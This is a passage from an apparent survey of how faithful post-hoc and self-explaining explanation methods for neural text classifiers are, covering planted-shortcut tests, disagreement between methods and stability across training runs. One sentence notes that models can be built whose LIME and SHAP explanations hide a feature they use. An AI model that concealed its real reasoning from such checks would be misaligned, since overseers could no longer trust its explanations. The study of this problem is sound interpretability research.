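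On the LSTM, ranking tokens by the size of their slopes worked poorly for shortcuts that used two tokens. A precision of about 0.5 can mean that a method reliably finds one of the two and misses the other. For the token-in-context shortcut in the toxicity data, a user would have had to read an average of 26 tokens down the ranking to find both. Bastings and colleagues suspect that slopes are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections let signals bypass layers, but they did not test this.

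The poor result for integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the method's settings. Using the mask token as the baseline helped in most cases. With that baseline, explaining the probability instead of the raw score lowered precision for single tokens from 0.80 to about 0.52. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

With the zero baseline, integrated gradients did exactly as well on BERT as a single gradient multiplied by the embedding. Layer normalisation may explain this. It cancels changes of scale, so shrinking all the embeddings towards zero barely affects the rest of the network. The gradients along the path from zero to the full embeddings then differ in size but keep the same proportions between tokens, so averaging them does not change how the tokens rank.

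With enough samples, LIME was the most dependable method across the two networks. For the ordered pair in IMDb reviews, its precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.70 with 1,000, and hardly improved after that. Replacing words with the unknown-word placeholder usually worked better than using the mask token, and deleting them was worse on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the placeholder did well because it had appeared in the classifiers' training on the task. That supports the objection to out-of-distribution inputs, which applies to LIME as much as to deletion tests.

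These results come from one trained model per setting, and the planted shortcuts were unusually clear because they always determined the label. A method that misses them is unlikely to find subtler ones, but a method that finds them may still miss a shortcut that only makes a label more likely. The test also covers only shortcuts that consist of particular words. A user would struggle to recognise a grammatical pattern, for example, from highlighted words.

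### Words a network did not use

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) designed a test that needs no artificial tokens. They used the network by Lei and colleagues, in which a selector picks words from the text and a predictor receives only those words. An explanation that ranks an unselected word highest therefore appears to be wrong.

The selector could still pass on information about the unselected words through which words it chose, as in the Trojan explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. To rule this out, Camburu and colleagues ran the network again on the selected words alone. If the network selects all of them again, it also makes the same prediction, so deleting all the other words has no effect on the prediction. They discarded every text that failed this check, between 16 and 72 percent depending on the task.

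Some selected words might be unimportant too, because the selector's training favored unbroken phrases. Camburu and colleagues therefore counted a selected word as clearly relevant only if removing it changed the output by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They required at least one such word per text. A correct ranking should put every clearly relevant word above all the unselected ones.

They trained three networks to predict beer ratings from reviews, one each for appearance, aroma and palate, and kept about 44,600 reviews in total. They tested LIME, SHAP and L2X, which trains a second network to select the words that carry the most information about the prediction. The table shows the percentage of reviews on which each method made a mistake.

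| Mistake | Rating | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected word ranked first | Appearance | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| | Aroma | 14.8 | 4.2 | 13.0 |
| | Palate | 2.9 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Any unselected word above a clearly relevant one | Appearance | 24.4 | 16.8 | 28.9 |
| | Aroma | 32.1 | 13.5 | 31.6 |
| | Palate | 13.9 | 9.2 | 29.8 |

Camburu and colleagues report using 10,000 samples per review for LIME, so too few samples are unlikely to explain all of its mistakes. L2X was at a disadvantage because the user has to specify how many words matter, and the number has to be the same for every review. Camburu and colleagues set it to the average number of words that people had highlighted, between 13 and 23, although most reviews had only one or two clearly relevant words.

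In one review, the palate network selected only the word "gorgeous", but LIME and SHAP ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest. "Mouthfeel" is a sensible reason for a palate rating, so people judging these explanations by eye might well have approved of them. The correct explanation, "gorgeous", would have looked odd because the word normally describes appearance.

Some of these may not be mistakes, depending on what an explanation should describe. The test uses the pointwise notion from the previous section, whereas LIME and SHAP aim at neighbourhood explanations. If a review contains a second word of praise that would have determined the prediction without the first, a neighbourhood explanation should reasonably credit it, but the test counts this as an error.

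To check further for such backup words, Camburu proposes running the network on the unselected words alone. If the prediction differs from the one for an empty text, at least one of these words can affect the output. The check misses backup words that affect the output only in combination with a selected word. The test can also penalise a method unfairly if the effects of unselected words cancel out, since deleting all of them together then changes nothing. Camburu expects this to be rare and regards the test as a way to catch failures, not a complete measure of faithfulness.

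### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Tests with a known cause are possible only for specially prepared classifiers. For other classifiers, users must rely on measures such as sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a classifier that reads four features, treated here as words. Its score for the complete text is 20, and adding a word never lowers the score. Deleting only the first word lowers the score by 12, and deleting only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The table compares three possible explanations, using the two highest-ranked words for sufficiency and comprehensiveness and single-word deletions for infidelity.

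| Attributions for the four words | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure, and any two measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one word, but its top two words score only 1 on their own, because the first word has little effect without the third and fourth. Deleting either the third or the fourth word alone has a small effect, but deleting both lowers the score by 19.

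The example also contradicts a central idea of *DeepFaith*, in which Guo and colleagues argue that one explanation can be optimal on all ten of their measures, including versions of infidelity and the deletion curve. Their proof assumes that a certain best explanation exists, and derives that deleting a set of words with a larger total attribution always causes a larger fall in the score. "Not good" breaks this rule. Attributions in *DeepFaith* are never negative, so the total for both words is at least as large as the attribution of "not", but deleting both words lowers the negative score by 0.4 and deleting "not" alone lowers it by 0.8.

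Shanklin and colleagues argue that all the measures test whether a claim about the model is accurate, but that a list of highlighted words doesn't specify the claim. The list could mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to support it, and one claim can be true of a prediction when the other is false. They therefore reject both the view that researchers disagree about what faithfulness means and the view that the measures are noisy attempts to capture the same quantity. They argue that the purpose of an explanation has to determine which claim to test, and that whoever picks a measure should justify the choice by that purpose.

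Sufficiency is a reasonable measure for someone who wants to show readers a short extract instead of a whole document. Comprehensiveness is more relevant for someone who wants to know which words to remove to change a text classifier's decision. Infidelity suits someone who wants to predict the effect of edits, provided the test makes the same kinds of edits.

Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, that selects these reasons by their Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each have a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments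 and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this notice but make others worse. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one does not remove the penalty, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports comparing applicants with people who only just qualified, but does not settle how to treat factors that act together.

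## How much explanations vary between runs, models and methods

Another way to test an explanation method is to change something that should make no difference and see whether the explanation stays the same. This is simpler than deleting words or planting a shortcut. Researchers have tried it with the training run, the wording of the text and the explanation method itself.

If an explanation changes after someone retrains the network or rewords the text, the method may be unreliable, or the network may have reached its label in a different way. If two methods disagree about the same network and text, the network can't be the reason. Either at least one method is wrong or they measure different things. Methods that rely on sampling, such as LIME, also vary between runs on the same network and text, so variation from any other source means little unless it exceeds this noise.

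### Two trainings of the same classifier

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, built classifiers from pretrained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each, adding two layers to each network to turn its output into label scores. The classifiers labelled financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and complete IMDB reviews, and matched biographies to one of 28 professions.

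Zafar and colleagues trained every classifier twice, changing only the random starting weights of the added layers. They compared explanations only on texts that both versions labeled the same way, which were between 88 and 98 percent of the test texts. For each version, they listed the quarter of the tokens with the highest attributions. They measured the overlap between the two lists by dividing the number of tokens on both by the number on at least one.

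In one example, both versions gave a positive label to a sentence praising "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". The first version's six top tokens included "substance" and "coloring", and the second's included "heart" and "suspense". Only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists, so the overlap was 20 percent (2 of 10 distinct tokens).

A second test compared the first version with an "untrained" copy, whose added layers had random weights. A method that describes what the classifier has learned should give this copy very different attributions. The table shows the average overlap, in percent, across the 16 combinations of network and dataset. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over several noisy copies of the input.

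| Method | Two trainings | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Size of slopes | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would overlap by about 14 percent, so none of these results is close to chance. An overlap of 56 percent means the two lists share roughly 72 percent of their tokens. More worryingly, the gradient-based methods' explanations for the first trained version resembled those for the untrained copy nearly as much as they resembled those for the second trained version. Only SHAP clearly separated the two cases.

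However, the copy was still partly trained, because it kept the whole pretrained network, including any layers that training had adjusted to the task. Gradients for the embeddings depend on every layer between the embeddings and the output, which may be why new weights in the last two layers changed these gradients so little.

Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens in order of attribution until the label changed. For the untrained BERT on SST-2, this took 26 percent of the tokens in SHAP's order and 49 percent in random order. They count this as a failure because the model had not learned the task. But a network with random weights still computes its output from the words, and a faithful method should find the words that affect that output. The result does show that a classifier can get a good deletion score without having learned anything sensible.

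### Equal labels, different computations

Zafar and colleagues present the comparison of two training runs as a practical test of implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom, so if its attributions differ between the two trained networks, they must compute different functions, even if they agree on nearly every label.

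The toy classifier shows how easily this can happen. If retraining lowers the positive score of "not" from 0.3 to 0.05 and leaves the other three scores unchanged, all four texts keep their labels, and "not good" keeps its score of 0.1. Deleting "good" from "not good" raised the score to 0.3 in the original classifier, but lowers it to 0.05 in the retrained one. The correct leave-one-out score of "good" is therefore −0.2 for the original classifier and +0.05 for the retrained one.

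Such differences can easily arise in real texts. Zafar and colleagues suggest that a review may contain several words of praise, each enough for a positive label. Two training runs can then rely on different words, which resemble the interchangeable features in the theorem by Caraker and colleagues.

Variation between training runs is therefore weak evidence against an explanation method, but it still matters to users. Two people who use different versions of a classifier may get the same decision with different reasons. Someone who acts on those reasons, for example by investing in a financial product, would be relying partly on chance differences in training.

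### Sentences instead of tokens

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated both tests with sentences as the units of explanation. They used IMDB reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. The classifier had to label the Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. SHAP can score sentences directly by removing whole sentences instead of tokens.

With BERT on IMDB, the two trainings gave the same top quarter of sentences in 53 percent of reviews, but never the same top quarter of tokens. The trained and untrained versions had no top sentences in common in 49 percent of reviews, and no top tokens in common in 8 percent. Sentences also gave more stable results across trainings on the medical abstracts, but on the Wikipedia articles tokens did better for all four networks. With integrated gradients, sentences usually did better than tokens in the comparison of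 two trainings and worse in the comparison with an untrained copy.

Part of this difference comes from the measure. The top quarter of an eight-sentence review is two sentences, so the overlap can only be 0, 33 or 100 percent. Complete agreement and complete disagreement are both much more likely with two sentences than with fifty tokens.

Using sentences instead of tokens also reduced SHAP's sampling noise. When the researchers ran SHAP ten times on the same text and model, the median overlap between runs was 12 to 67 points higher for sentences than for tokens. A text has far fewer sentences than tokens, so the same number of samples covers a larger share of the possible combinations. The advantage often disappeared when they computed SHAP for tokens and summed the values within each sentence.

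Crowd workers then labelled texts with or without the explanations highlighted. On IMDB, they were right 87 percent of the time without highlighting, 84 percent with highlighted sentences and 80 percent with highlighted tokens. On the harder Wikipedia task, the figures were 62, 65 and 61 percent, differences that could be due to chance. More stable explanations did not clearly help people with either task.

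### Small changes to the text

In the 2023 study that measured LIME's sampling noise, Burger and colleagues also searched for small edits that would change its explanations. They replaced words with near-synonyms, changing at most a tenth of the text, or three words if the text was short. The edits could not change the label or any of the words that LIME had ranked highest.

One text described a skin rash and joint pain. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in LIME's explanation, although the classifier predicted the same disease.

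The table shows how many of LIME's top words stayed among the top words afterwards, for classifiers built on DistilBERT. It counts the top five words for film reviews, the top three for symptom descriptions and the top two for tweets.

| Texts | LIME repeated on the same text | Random replacements | Replacements chosen to change the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 83% | 84% | 75% |
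| Symptom descriptions | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| Tweets | 89% | 72% | 71% |

The chosen edits had a real but moderate effect. On IMDB, repeating LIME without any edits removed about one in six of the top words, and the chosen edits removed one in four. Random replacements made no difference beyond the noise, so an incidental change of synonym in a film review would probably not alter the explanation much. Tweets were more sensitive, but they averaged only 11 words, so changing three of them is a substantial edit.

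The apparent size of the effect also depends on how one compares two explanations. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a description of heartburn. The similarity between the explanations before and after the edit ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. Part of the reason is that most measures treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated, so the explanation seems to have lost an important word when that word has only been replaced by its synonym.

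In this later study, the edits could also replace highly ranked words. An edit counted as successful if it reduced the similarity to 50 percent or less. The table shows how often edits succeeded for the symptom descriptions, first with exact matching and then with partial credit for near-synonyms.

| Measure of similarity | Exact matching | Credit for near-synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard: share of words in common | 98% | 8% |
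| Spearman: how far words move in the ranking | 92% | 0% |
| Kendall: number of positions with different words | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, with most weight on the top words | 24% | 24% |

LIME appears extremely fragile under the first measure with exact matching, but fairly stable if near-synonyms receive credit. Kendall's measure is so strict that LIME's sampling noise alone nearly counts as a successful edit. This objection applies less to the 2023 results, because the edits did not change the top words, which could only lose their rank to other words.

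Even a real change in the explanation may not be an error in LIME. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that getting the same label before and after an edit is very weak evidence that the model reasoned the same way, since a network reduces a long calculation to one of a few labels. If an edit changes the calculation but not the label, a faithful method should give a different explanation.

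Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, make a related objection to stability tests on image classifiers. They found that adding slight random noise to a picture changed the label of about half the noisy copies, so such tests can end up measuring the fragility of the network. They propose comparing an input x only with nearby inputs x̃ whose score for the predicted label, F, is about the same:

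instability(x) = E[‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖], where |F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ

Here g gives the list of attributions, ‖ ‖ is the distance between two such lists, and E is the average over the nearby inputs. Holding the score constant is better than holding only the label constant, but Kiourti and colleagues set δ so high in their experiments that the score could vary almost as much as it could without changing the label. Even a small δ would not guarantee that the network processed two texts in the same way, because different computations can produce the same score.

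### Different methods, same prediction

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most considered two explanations to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost none compared the sizes of the attributions, because they knew that LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

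Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures and applied them to an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic. They compared the top 11 words from LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods. "Feature agreement" is the share of top words that two methods have in common. It was 0.61 between the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, one of the higher results. "Rank agreement" counts only shared words with the same rank in both explanations, and was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

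Rank agreement exaggerates the problem, though. If two methods rank the same 11 words identically, except that one puts the last word first, every word changes position, so rank agreement is zero. The rank correlation over all words was more moderate, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between SHAP and the others.

Agreement also depends on the network. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared five methods on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which takes all pairs of tokens and subtracts the share that two methods rank in opposite orders from the share they rank in the same order. (This is the usual definition, unlike the position count that Burger and colleagues used.)

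| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average over pairs of methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| LIME and integrated gradients, IMDB | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and integrated gradients, SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The averages leave out pairs in which one method is a variant of the other. A τ of 0.43 means that two methods order about 71 percent of token pairs the same way, and 0.11 means about 55 percent, where chance would give 50. Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, because τ counts the order of two irrelevant words as much as the order of the two most important ones. The settings may also have contributed. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for integrated gradients, and Bastings and colleagues found that the method often missed the planted tokens in their BERT classifiers with that baseline.

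### What to do about disagreement

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a network that predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending, and studied how they chose between them. Participants chose SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements involving it, but chose the slope multiplied by the input only 7 percent of the time.

About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were about which explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition selects for plausible explanations, and can hide the kind of absurd shortcut that an explanation should reveal.

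Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Some researchers have judged new methods by how closely their word rankings correlate with those of established methods. Neely and colleagues reject this practice. Without a known right answer, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. A ranking of words also captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. In "not good", for example, integrated gradients and leave-one-out disagree about the sign of "good" because they measure different things.

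*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree on it, with an adjustable setting for how much they disagree. This can make sense if the training produces a simpler model. For example, the toy classifier would be linear without its negation term, and integrated gradients, LRP and leave-one-out would all give "not" −0.2 and "good" +0.4. But such training can't settle which method was right about the original model. Agreement also doesn't prove that an explanation is complete. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people can build models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide a feature the model uses.

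### Preferences for certain words and positions

Methods may also disagree because some favour particular words or positions regardless of the text's content. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this with texts of 20 randomly ordered tokens, each text labelled at random so that there was nothing to learn. One dataset used only full stops and commas, another used "table", "the" and full stops, and a third used different punctuation marks, each appearing once.

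Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger version, ten times on each dataset. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers then recorded which token each method ranked first in 1,000 test texts. An unbiased method should rank each position and each type of token first about equally often.

They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The table shows the average distance over the three datasets. One version of integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the input, as in the usual formula, and the other uses the average slope alone.

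| Method | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Token type: BERT | Token type: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain slope | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Slope × input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, average slope only | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

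The plain slope had the strongest position bias. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, it was strongly biased towards the first token of the text. Integrated gradients had less position bias there, but was biased towards full stops over commas. ModernBERT, the newer network, generally produced less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens.

Some of these preferences may come from the classifiers. A network trained on random labels can still learn accidental patterns, and might respond more to the first token than to the others. But all the methods explained the same networks, so the differences between methods can't come from the networks alone.

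The plain gradient's poor result seems to conflict with experiments by Bastings and colleagues, where gradient size was the best indicator of planted tokens in BERT. The two findings are compatible if a method's attributions follow a strong signal when there is one and otherwise reflect the method's own biases. Attributions for uncertain predictions would then be the least trustworthy.

Kamp and colleagues also found that the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was always the one furthest from an even spread. They cautiously suggest that an explanation unlike the others is more likely to be wrong. But in this experiment the pattern is almost mathematically necessary, because if most methods are near an even spread, the one furthest from it will usually also be furthest from the rest.

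Findings from random data may not carry over to real tasks, so Kamp and colleagues also ran an experiment on ordinary English, using classifiers that detect causal statements. Each text consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the data included all six orders of the three. If one sentence provides the strongest evidence, a method without position bias should highlight it wherever it appears. Across the six orders, the method should therefore choose the first, second and third positions equally often.

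The classifiers were almost always right on this task, and the biases were much smaller. With BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements, where there was no clear evidence to highlight. With ModernBERT, the distance from an even spread was at most 0.11, for SHAP on the causal texts, and 0.01 for LIME on the same texts. Users can run the same check on any text whose sentences make sense in another order, by reordering them and seeing whether the highlighting moves with the sentence or stays in place.

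## Why some researchers prefer explanations from the model itself

A post-hoc method reconstructs the reasons for a prediction from outside the model, and different methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. Some researchers prefer to build models that produce their own explanations. They argue that a written explanation can describe how words act together, that people find it easier to understand, that training on explanations improves the model, and that the explanation is tied to the computation behind the prediction. These claims apply to different kinds of self-explaining model.

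### Selecting words before classifying them

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the selector-predictor network that served as a test case in earlier sections. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being chosen. The program draws a selection z from these probabilities, with z_t = 1 if word t is chosen and 0 if not. The predictor then sees only the chosen words, which are called the rationale. Training minimises the average value of

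cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second counts the chosen words, and the third counts the places where a stretch of chosen words begins or ends. Training therefore favours a few short phrases, and nobody has to mark the right words in advance.

The average beer review in the data had 145 words and therefore 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, far too many to try. Training instead draws a few selections per review and adjusts the selector so that those with a high loss become less likely. The chosen words were poor in the first rounds and improved only after some exploration. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as a drawback of the design that both parts are hard to train together from labels alone, and notes that later work trained them separately.

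Lei and colleagues trained one network for each aspect of a beer. They judged the rationales on 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspect that each sentence discussed. The table shows the percentage of chosen words from sentences about the right aspect. Every method chose about 13 percent of the words for appearance and 7 percent for each of the other two aspects.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
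|---|---|---|---|
| Selector-predictor network | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Network with attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |

The network also predicted ratings almost as well as one that read the full text. According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), it usually needed no more than 30 percent of the words.

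The scores in the table measure plausibility, which is how closely a network's rationale matches the words a person would pick. Reviewers who liked a beer's taste tended to like its smell too, and the ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5 percent. A network could therefore have predicted the smell rating from praise of the taste, and a rationale that accurately showed this would have scored badly. Lei and colleagues reduced this risk by training on reviews in which the ratings differed more.

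### Writing a sentence

Other models generate explanations of their predictions in ordinary language. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) started with SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers paid 6,325 crowd workers to explain the correct labels, and collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each test pair.

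One pair is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The worker explained the contradiction by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Workers had to highlight the important words and then use at least half of them in their explanation. The researchers also had workers rewrite the 11 percent of explanations that merely fitted the two sentences into a template such as "Just because … doesn't mean …". In a sample of 1,000 explanations, they judged 9.6 percent to be wrong. Among the explanations for entailment, the share was 19.5 percent.

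They then built two kinds of model from LSTMs. The predict-then-explain model turns the two sentences into one list of numbers, from which a classifier computes the label. A second component receives the same numbers and the label, and writes the explanation word by word. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

with α = 0.6. The explain-then-predict model consists of two networks trained separately. One writes an explanation of the sentence pair, and the other sees only this explanation and predicts the label.

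The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit, and counted only the pairs the model had labelled correctly.

| Model | Correct labels (%) | Correct explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01 | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96 | 34.68 |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59 | 49.8 |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71 | 64.27 |

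Explaining first lowered accuracy by a little over two points and produced much better explanations, though the order may not be the only reason for the improvement. The researchers chose the predict-then-explain model's settings purely for label accuracy but chose the other two models' settings for the quality of the text, and attention accounts for about half of the total gain. An explanation also counts as "correct" if it is a good argument for the right label, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached that label.

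Automatic grading would not have revealed that about two thirds of the predict-then-explain model's explanations were wrong. On BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording, the model's explanations scored 22.40 when compared with two human explanations, nearly the same as a third human explanation, which scored 22.51.

These results are for small networks from 2018, and current language models write far more fluently. The two designs still matter because whether the label or the explanation comes first determines what the explanation can influence.

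### A language model with named parts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea to a general language model, which amounts to a classifier with the whole vocabulary as its labels. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has eight billion parameters and learned from about 1.35 trillion tokens by filling in masked ones. Its last steps differ from those of an ordinary transformer. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the list of numbers for each token, h, into three parts:

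h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the embeddings of named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts without names, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of any token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of output weights for y. Each concept's contribution can be read off exactly, without sampling or a baseline.

The module needs names for its concepts, and no suitable list existed. Guide Labs had a language model attach about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into some 33,600 concepts. A smaller network labelled the rest of the training text. These labels state only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. If the module gives concept c the probability k_{c,t} at token t, the training therefore compares the label with

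P(c occurs in the passage) = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_{c,t})

where t runs over the masked tokens. Three tokens with a probability of 0.2 each give 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49 for the passage. Two further penalties push u to cover what the named concepts miss and to avoid repeating what they already contain. Early in training the program feeds the correct concepts forward in place of the module's guesses, and it later does so about half the time.

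The model came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the module on the same data. The module slightly changed the rate at which loss fell with more computation, but the developers found no penalty that grew with computation. Larger training runs did better on all four of their measures of interpretability.

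One of these measures is the share of a token's score that comes from the concept module. For Steerling-8B, this share was 0.876. It includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones. If the named concepts contributed 2 to a score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 7/8, or 0.875, even though named concepts contributed only a quarter of the score. So a high value doesn't mean that people can understand most of the prediction.

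### Describing how words act together

Camburu and colleagues argue that highlighted words cannot express relations. If a method highlights "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", a reader cannot tell whether the model learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman. The reader also cannot tell that the model matched "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors".

In the even smaller case of "not good", integrated gradients gives "not" −0.5 and "good" +0.1. A reader could easily think the classifier is weighing a bad word against a mildly good one. The sentence "'not' reverses the effect of 'good'" describes what happens. It also holds for the text "good" alone, where the attributions for "not good" would be misleading.

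This argument is sound against explanations that give each word a single number, but not against post-hoc explanations in general. The decision tree in *LIMEtree* is post-hoc and gives "not good" its own branch. A table of the classifier's scores for all four texts also shows the reversal, along with its size, which the sentence omits.

Not all self-explaining models have the advantage either. A rationale is a set of highlighted words and has the same limitation as any other set of highlighted words. Steerling-8B reports contributions that add up, much like attributions. These might show that a concept such as "unfavourable opinion" raised the score of the next word, without showing that the concept became active because "not" preceded "good".

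### Whether people understand the model better

One way to test whether explanations help people understand a model is to show them some of its predictions with explanations, then ask them to predict its output on new texts. Camburu calls this arguably the most effective kind of evaluation, though an expensive one. Results for word-based explanations have been disappointing. In the 2020 study by Hase and Bansal, neither LIME nor anchors clearly helped students predict a sentiment classifier's output. When Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues asked crowd workers to label film reviews themselves, highlighting the important words or sentences lowered the workers' accuracy.

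Hase and Bansal also tested a self-explaining model, which classifies a text by its similarity to stored examples and shows the example it used. This helped people predict how the model would respond to edited inputs. The result is modest evidence for self-explanation, but the explanations were examples rather than written reasons.

The argument for explanations written as sentences relies mostly on the reasonable assumption that everyone can read them. Camburu and colleagues did not test whether their models' explanations helped readers predict the models' outputs. Such a test would have to hide the explanation for each new text, because the explanations tend to reveal the label. A network that read only the human-written explanations in e-SNLI predicted the correct label 96.83 percent of the time.

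Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, so asking readers whether an explanation is clear would not settle the matter either.

Guide Labs also ran a study with people, but on a different question. Annotators saw the words most strongly associated with a concept in the training texts and rated how well several names fitted those words, from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from.

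| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Language model (the name Steerling-8B uses) | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The names were therefore at least as good as the ones people wrote, although this part of the study covered only 34 concepts and eight annotators. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, annotators found a recognisable idea in the words 55 percent of the time. This kind of explanation needs good names, but good names do not show that people who see them understand the model's outputs any better.

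### Whether training on explanations improves the model

People learn from explanations as well as examples, and a classifier might too. The e-SNLI experiments offer limited support for this idea. Accuracy on SNLI itself did not rise when the network was also trained to explain its labels.

Camburu and colleagues then used the network's sentence representations, unchanged, as input to simple classifiers for ten other tasks. Compared with a network trained on labels alone, the one trained on explanations was significantly better on four tasks and worse on one. The gains were small, such as a rise from 88.46 to 88.78 percent in classifying phrases as positive or negative. As a control, they trained a network to reproduce the two input sentences instead of an explanation. It was significantly worse on six tasks and better on two, so the benefit did not come simply from learning to generate text.

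On sentence pairs from other collections, accuracy rose by 0.27 points on one and 0.16 on another, MultiNLI, both less than the variation between training runs. The quality of the explanations fell much more. Among correctly labelled pairs, 30.64 percent had a correct explanation in the first collection and 1.92 percent in MultiNLI, where most explanations were off-topic or made no sense. Camburu also cites work by Rajani and colleagues in which explanations did raise accuracy on common-sense questions.

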